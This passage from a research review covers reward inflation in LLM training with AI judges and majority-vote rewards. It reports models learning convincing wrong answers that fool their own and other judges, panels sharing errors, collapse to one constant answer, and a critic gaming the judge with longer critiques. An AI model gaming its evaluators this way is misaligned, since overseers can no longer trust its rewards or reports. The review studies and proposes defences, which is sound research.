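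Part of the rise could still have come from changes in the judge, since the same model wrote and judged the answers. Zhou therefore had the original model, kept frozen, judge answers to 128 of the questions from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.65 on the earlier answers to 0.89 on the later ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Since the judge hadn't changed, the wrong answers had become more convincing. They were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes, not padded with praise or extra steps, and the ones the judge accepted were shorter on average than before.

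In the self-rewarding experiments on safety questions, by contrast, freezing the judge prevented most of the decline. But those models started with about 90% good answers, while Qwen3-4B started with 21%, so its training had far more wrong answers to reinforce. Zhou also froze the judge only for scoring afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how far training against the frozen judge would have gone.

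### The errors fool other judges too

If one model accepts a wrong answer because of a quirk of its own, a different model should reject it. Zhou gave the answers to judges not used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
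| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted a larger share of wrong answers, but the increase was smallest for Llama, so some of the exploitation was specific to Qwen. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, only slightly fewer than Llama alone. It accepted 65% on average over the three runs.

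A panel that requires unanimity works well if its members make different mistakes. If these three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted 0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76 = 24% of the wrong answers before training, but it actually accepted 44%. After training, independent judges would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92 = 48%, not far below the actual 55%. By then, the panel's failures came less from shared errors than from how many wrong answers each judge accepted on its own.

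A simple model accounts for both effects. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If three judges erred independently at that rate, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. In this model, all three accept 0.9³ = 73% of the plausible half and almost none of the rest, or 36.5% overall. If training makes 90% of wrong answers plausible, all three accept 66%.

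Zhou proves a general version for judges that all respond to the same signs of plausibility. A panel cannot reject answers that every member finds convincing, whether it requires unanimity or a majority. The proof covers any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection. It assumes that whatever makes an answer more plausible to one judge never makes it less plausible to another, so it does not apply to a judge that checks answers in some other way.

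Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. The false-positive rate of the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, also rose from 56% to 85%. Requiring unanimity has the same weakness as taking the lower of two critics' estimates, because both methods correct only errors on which the judges or critics differ.

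### Training against a separate, frozen judge

In Zhou's main experiment, the errors developed while the model acted as its own judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used separate judges from the start and kept them frozen. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K with GRPO. The 12 model-judge pairs included judges from several model families, with up to 8 billion parameters.

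No combination raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 0.04 at any point, but the share of answers the judge accepted rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, that share rose from 0.57 to 0.91 for the smaller model, while the model's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. When Wang rewarded exact matches instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by about 0.05. The smaller model still showed no clear improvement, so the judge may not be the reason it failed to improve.

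These models wrote out their reasoning, and their mistakes were sometimes obvious. In one accepted answer, every step was correct until the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Late in training, a Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters accepted about half of the wrong answers, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but an OLMo-2 judge of the same size as the Qwen one did much worse. Wrong answers that fooled one judge also transferred to others less than in Zhou's experiment. Those that fooled the two larger Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama model, but those that fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly did.

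### How many votes is a panel worth?

Judges share errors even on answers that nobody has trained to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

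independent judges. Here ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take this above 1/0.391 = 2.6.

The majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. With the same individual error rates but independent errors, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

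More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies. Each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula, the three were worth 1.4 votes.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. The majority vote of these three judges was 93.3% accurate. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five small open-weight ones was worth 3.8 votes but reached only 91.5%, because the small models were much less accurate. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the frontier models had less of an advantage, and the mixed panel did best. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data, and the panel was worth only 2.6 votes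 but still beat every individual judge. A panel can average out the errors its members don't share, but training can exploit the shared errors unopposed.

### Making the judge answer first

A judge can also work out the answer itself. Zhou first prompted the judge to solve the problem independently and to reject the answer if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write "My answer:" followed by its own solution before making any comparison, and accepted the candidate's answer only if the two matched. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%, even though the candidate's answer was visible throughout. Hiding that answer until the judge had finished its solution gave about the same result, and the judge then still accepted 97% of correct answers.

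The judge's own error rate limits how often this method can fail. Suppose the candidate's answer is wrong. The judge accepts it only if its own answer is the same, in which case its own answer is wrong too. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ judge's error rate = 1 − judge's accuracy.

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so if it accepted only answers that matched its own, it would accept wrong answers at most 7% of the time. The actual rate of 1.2% is lower because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem usually differ. With the simple instruction to solve the problem independently, the judge accepted wrong answers at ten times that limit, so it can't have been comparing the candidate's answer with an independent solution.

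The judge's accuracy in this formula must be measured on the problems the candidate got wrong, which are likely to be harder than average. If the judge is wrong on 30% of those, the limit is 30%. The judge will still accept a mistake if both models misread a question in the same way, because their answers will match.

Committing to its own answer before reading the candidate's solution gives the judge information that the candidate did not supply. The candidate can still make its solution more persuasive, but this no longer raises its score once the judge has written down a different number.

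Zhou also used the version with the hidden answer as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. The method removed the inflation, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

The comparison between the two kinds of judge somewhat overstates the benefit of having the judge solve the problem first. That judge also used a different acceptance rule, an exact match instead of the judge's opinion, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole improvement. In a later experiment, it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens while the ordinary judge could write only 256, so some of the difference may come from the extra reasoning.

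The judge also had a large advantage over the model in training. Both were Qwen3-4B, but the model in training had to answer almost without reasoning and got 20% right, whereas the judge got 93%. A developer in that position could improve the answers far more by letting the model reason. The problem is harder when the judge is no better than the model it scores.

In a test on programming problems, a judge picked the most convincing of 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou ran the programs to see which ones worked. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the gap between the judge's approval and the true success rate was 0.59. Having the judge solve each problem first raised the gap to 0.64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. With a judge of 8 billion parameters, solving first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

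### When the gap stays small

Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low and leave room for inflation. When Qwen3 models reasoned in full, they solved 76% to 88% of the problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the model was already right 89% of the time, and the judge's pass rate ended slightly below the true accuracy.

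The gap can be small even when the judge is unreliable. In one test with full reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. The model got about 84% of the problems right, so these false approvals made up about 9% of all answers (0.16 × 0.54). On harder problems, the same judge could produce a much larger gap.

Inflation did not always occur, even at low accuracy. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, the pass rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three of five runs, while accuracy stayed near 0.24. In the other two runs, neither changed much. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, probably because training can reinforce wrong answers only if the judge sometimes accepts them, and Llama accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

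These models are all small, but the same problem occurs in larger models, even with full reasoning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller, frozen Gemini model as the judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). The model could reason at length before answering. Its reward kept rising during training, but its accuracy peaked and then fell.

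In their remedy, the model in training also plays a critic, which argues that a solution is wrong and gets a higher reward when the judge rejects it. This gives the judge information that the writer of the solution has an incentive to leave out, and it doesn't require the judge to solve the problem. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not fall afterwards. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with exact-match rewards.

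A critic may be especially useful for tasks such as research or long summaries, where two good answers rarely match and the commit-first rule doesn't apply directly. But the critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but sometimes left too little room to explain a real error.

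## Majority vote as the reward

Majority-vote training replaces the panel of judges with repeated attempts by a single model. The model answers each question many times. Attempts that match the most common final answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. In the spring of 2025, *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to mathematics. The model gains nothing by praising its own work, because only the final answer counts. But, as in self-rewarding, every update to the model also changes its evaluator.

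### Sixteen answers to one question

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Seven attempts give the same wrong answer, five give the right one, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. Majority vote gives the seven matching wrong attempts a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so the average reward is 7/16, or 0.44. GRPO subtracts this average, which leaves those seven with a credit of +0.56 each and the others with −0.44. Training therefore makes the right answer less likely. If the reward had come from an answer key, the five right attempts would have received +0.69 each and the rest −0.31.

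He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how training on this reward changes the model. If a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its previous version, the best policy for this reward multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). A real update moves the model only part of the way to that policy. If each update doubles the odds, the expected number of votes out of 16 changes as follows.

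| Updates | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers | Average reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0.44 | 31% |
| 1 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.61 | 22% |
| 2 | 12.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.76 | 14% |
| 4 | 14.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 4% |

Credit inflation, the average reward minus the accuracy, rises from 0.13 to 0.88. After four updates, about half of all groups of 16 contain no right answer.

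Before the first update, the right answer would still win a new vote by luck almost a quarter of the time, but after the update it would win only about 2% of the time. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1 whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes how a popular wrong answer becomes more likely, and uses an outside tool to correct the vote.

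### Early gains

Despite this, the first results were very good. Zuo and colleagues trained models on a test's questions without the answers, with a vote over 64 attempts per question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on the AIME.

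Some scores fell after training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on the AIME problems. Training also helped less on harder questions. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

If training on each question only reinforced the model's initial majority answer to that question, its final accuracy could not exceed the share of questions on which that answer was right. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above this limit on the AMC, an easier competition. Training on some questions must therefore have corrected the majority answer to others.

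### Why wrong votes can do little harm

When the majority is right, the vote gives the same rewards as an answer key. Zuo and colleagues argue that even a wrong majority gives many correct rewards, which they call "lucky hits", because a wrong answer that differs from the majority answer still gets 0. On the AIME, the initial majority was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because the most common answer made up just 16.6% of the attempts.

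That 92% makes the vote look more useful than it is. If the most common wrong answer has two votes out of 16 and the right answer has one, 13 of the 16 rewards are correct, but training reinforces only the two attempts that share that wrong answer.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) give a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. They measured that in batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions in the batch caused the rest. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority, but by their estimate the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. The gradients from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the gradients for correct answers shared a direction.

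The errors cancel only if they have nothing in common. In another test, Wilson and colleagues started from correct rewards and reversed about 20% of them. When they chose which ones to reverse at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they instead penalised the longest right answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the expected update and the correct direction fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction). When they reversed 31% this way, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

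Training with an answer key still worked better than training with votes. After 20 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on single attempts had risen almost as much with votes (24 points) as with an answer key (26 points). But the accuracy of its majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with a rise to 84.5% with an answer key.

### Collapse to a single answer

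The most damaging shared error is to give the same answer to every question. If a model always answers "0", every vote is unanimous and every reward is 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy for the majority-vote reward, and it may be easier to learn than mathematics. Once the model does this, the updates stop, as they do when a model always gives itself a perfect grade, and voting alone cannot undo the damage.

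They observed this collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained with correct answers. Its accuracy on other competitions peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved. Then the reward jumped and accuracy collapsed, as the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO. On an easier set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept up with a model trained with correct answers for longer, but its performance fell after more than two passes through the data.

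Better training settings delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. He and colleagues tuned them extensively for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and even the most stable version collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested several models and subjects in prolonged training. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, remained stable under majority voting, and only on mathematics.

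Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of questions. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but always saw it with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when there are only a few questions, a model can quickly settle on a separate answer to each, after which the updates stop. With a constant supply of new questions, the model continues to be rewarded for agreement, which it can reach on all of them by always giving the same answer. This would explain why the AIME results looked so good, since that test has only 30 questions.

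Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse on DAPO. Correct answers for 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop training. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three full passes. Taking all the labels from the initial model's votes also kept training stable and worked about as well as continually updating the votes.

### A bonus for rare answers

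Another approach is to pay the model for variety. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse an exploration bonus of

*c* × log(*G*/*N*)

for an answer that appears *N* times among *G* attempts. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts agree. Each of the 15 earns 1 + *c* log(16/15), and the odd one out earns *c* log 16. The rare answer earns more if *c* log 15 is greater than 1, which means that *c* must be above 0.37.

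This holds if the bonus is part of the reward from the start. GRPO usually divides each group's credits by the standard deviation of its rewards, and some designers add the bonus after this division. With 15 rewards of 1 and one of 0, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the division increases the gap between agreeing and disagreeing from 1 to 4.1. A bonus added after the division then requires a *c* of about 1.53 to overcome this gap. When seven attempts agree and nine do not, the standard deviation is 0.50 and the gap is 2.0.

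The division therefore favours agreement most strongly when a model has nearly collapsed, so such a model needs a larger bonus to recover. For questions with ten possible answers and 16 attempts, a bonus added after the division prevents collapse if *c* is above about 1.07 but reverses it only if *c* is above 1.53. Between these values, a model with varied answers keeps them and a collapsed model stays collapsed. If the designers add the bonus before the division, the division scales it together with the reward, and the threshold for both preventing and reversing collapse is 0.37.

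Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered 64 ten-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter each. Starting from varied answers, every run collapsed when the bonus was 20% below the predicted threshold, and none did when it was about 20% above. When the bonus was added after the division, a collapsed model stayed collapsed at bonus strengths that had kept a varied model from collapsing, and it recovered only above the higher threshold. The model mostly settled on the same letter for all the questions, although the theory treats each question separately.

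They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, half of which started with a wrong majority answer. With eight attempts per problem and *c* = 0.6, adding the bonus before the division kept the share of collapsed problems below 2%. Adding it after the division left 62% to 77% of problems collapsed, about as many as with no bonus.

The bonus kept right answers among the attempts but did not make them win the vote. With the bonus, at least one of 32 attempts was right on 71% of problems, compared with 56% without it, but single attempts were right 37% of the time, compared with 48%. In Hwang and Hwang's model of a single question, a bonus that treats all answers alike can never change their ranking, so a wrong answer that leads seven to five stays ahead. Correcting it requires information from an outside source, such as a verifier.

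### Rephrased questions and a slow teacher

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two ways to separate the vote from the answers it scores. In the first, a larger model rewords each question. The model in training answers both versions, and the majority answer to each becomes the label for the other. An error caused by a particular wording then receives less reward. But a model that answers "0" to everything agrees with itself on both versions, so this shortcut still receives the highest reward.

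The second method takes the votes from a "teacher", a copy of the model that changes slowly. After each step, the teacher's parameters become

α × teacher's parameters + (1 − α) × current model's parameters,

with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. The teacher thus moves 1% of the way towards the current model per step at first, and 0.01% at the end. If the model suddenly starts answering "0", it loses reward until the teacher's majority does the same. DQN's delayed copy serves a similar purpose, though it jumps to the new parameters at fixed intervals.

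The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,100 DAPO problems.

| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% | 4.6% |
| Plain majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Votes on rephrased questions | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% | 10.6% |
| Slow teacher's votes | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% | 14.3% |
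| Both | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% | 15.1% |
| Correct answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% | 20.6% |

Rephrasing kept training stable on an easier set of problems, but the model still collapsed on DAPO. With the slow teacher, training remained stable on both. Training with correct answers did better on the three competition sets, but not on GSM8K's school problems.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a frozen teacher, which never changed. Its labels stayed about as accurate as at the start. The slow teacher's labels improved, while those from plain voting eventually became almost entirely wrong. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.0% on GSM8K when trained with the slow teacher and 88.4% with the frozen one. A slow teacher can therefore pick up real improvements from the model being trained, but it would also pick up an error that lasted long enough. These runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so they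 do not show whether a slow teacher prevents collapse or delays it.

Plain voting also produced an example of the difference between reasoning and reward. On a problem that asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator, the model correctly found 109/33, added the numbers to get 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer.

### Consistency without an answer key

An answer key would show that 0 is wrong, but moral dilemmas have no answer key, so consistency is a tempting substitute. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma-4 model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism, and then judged every pair in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The method uses a tournament instead of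 a vote, but the reward still comes from the model's agreement with itself.

Training made the model more consistent on ambiguous moral choices. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But when the same conflict was retold from the other side, the model still sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%). It accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%. On fables, which have an accepted moral to compare with, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

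The model became a less consistent judge. On pairs of arguments that people had rated, it failed to reach a stable preference in 47.3% of cases, up from 33.5%. When it did reach one, it agreed with people about as often as before.

Consistency was also easy to produce without training. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four carefully chosen examples in the original model's prompt, only 2.1% of its verdicts changed with the order of the options. The model also sided with the storyteller less often, but it now accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.
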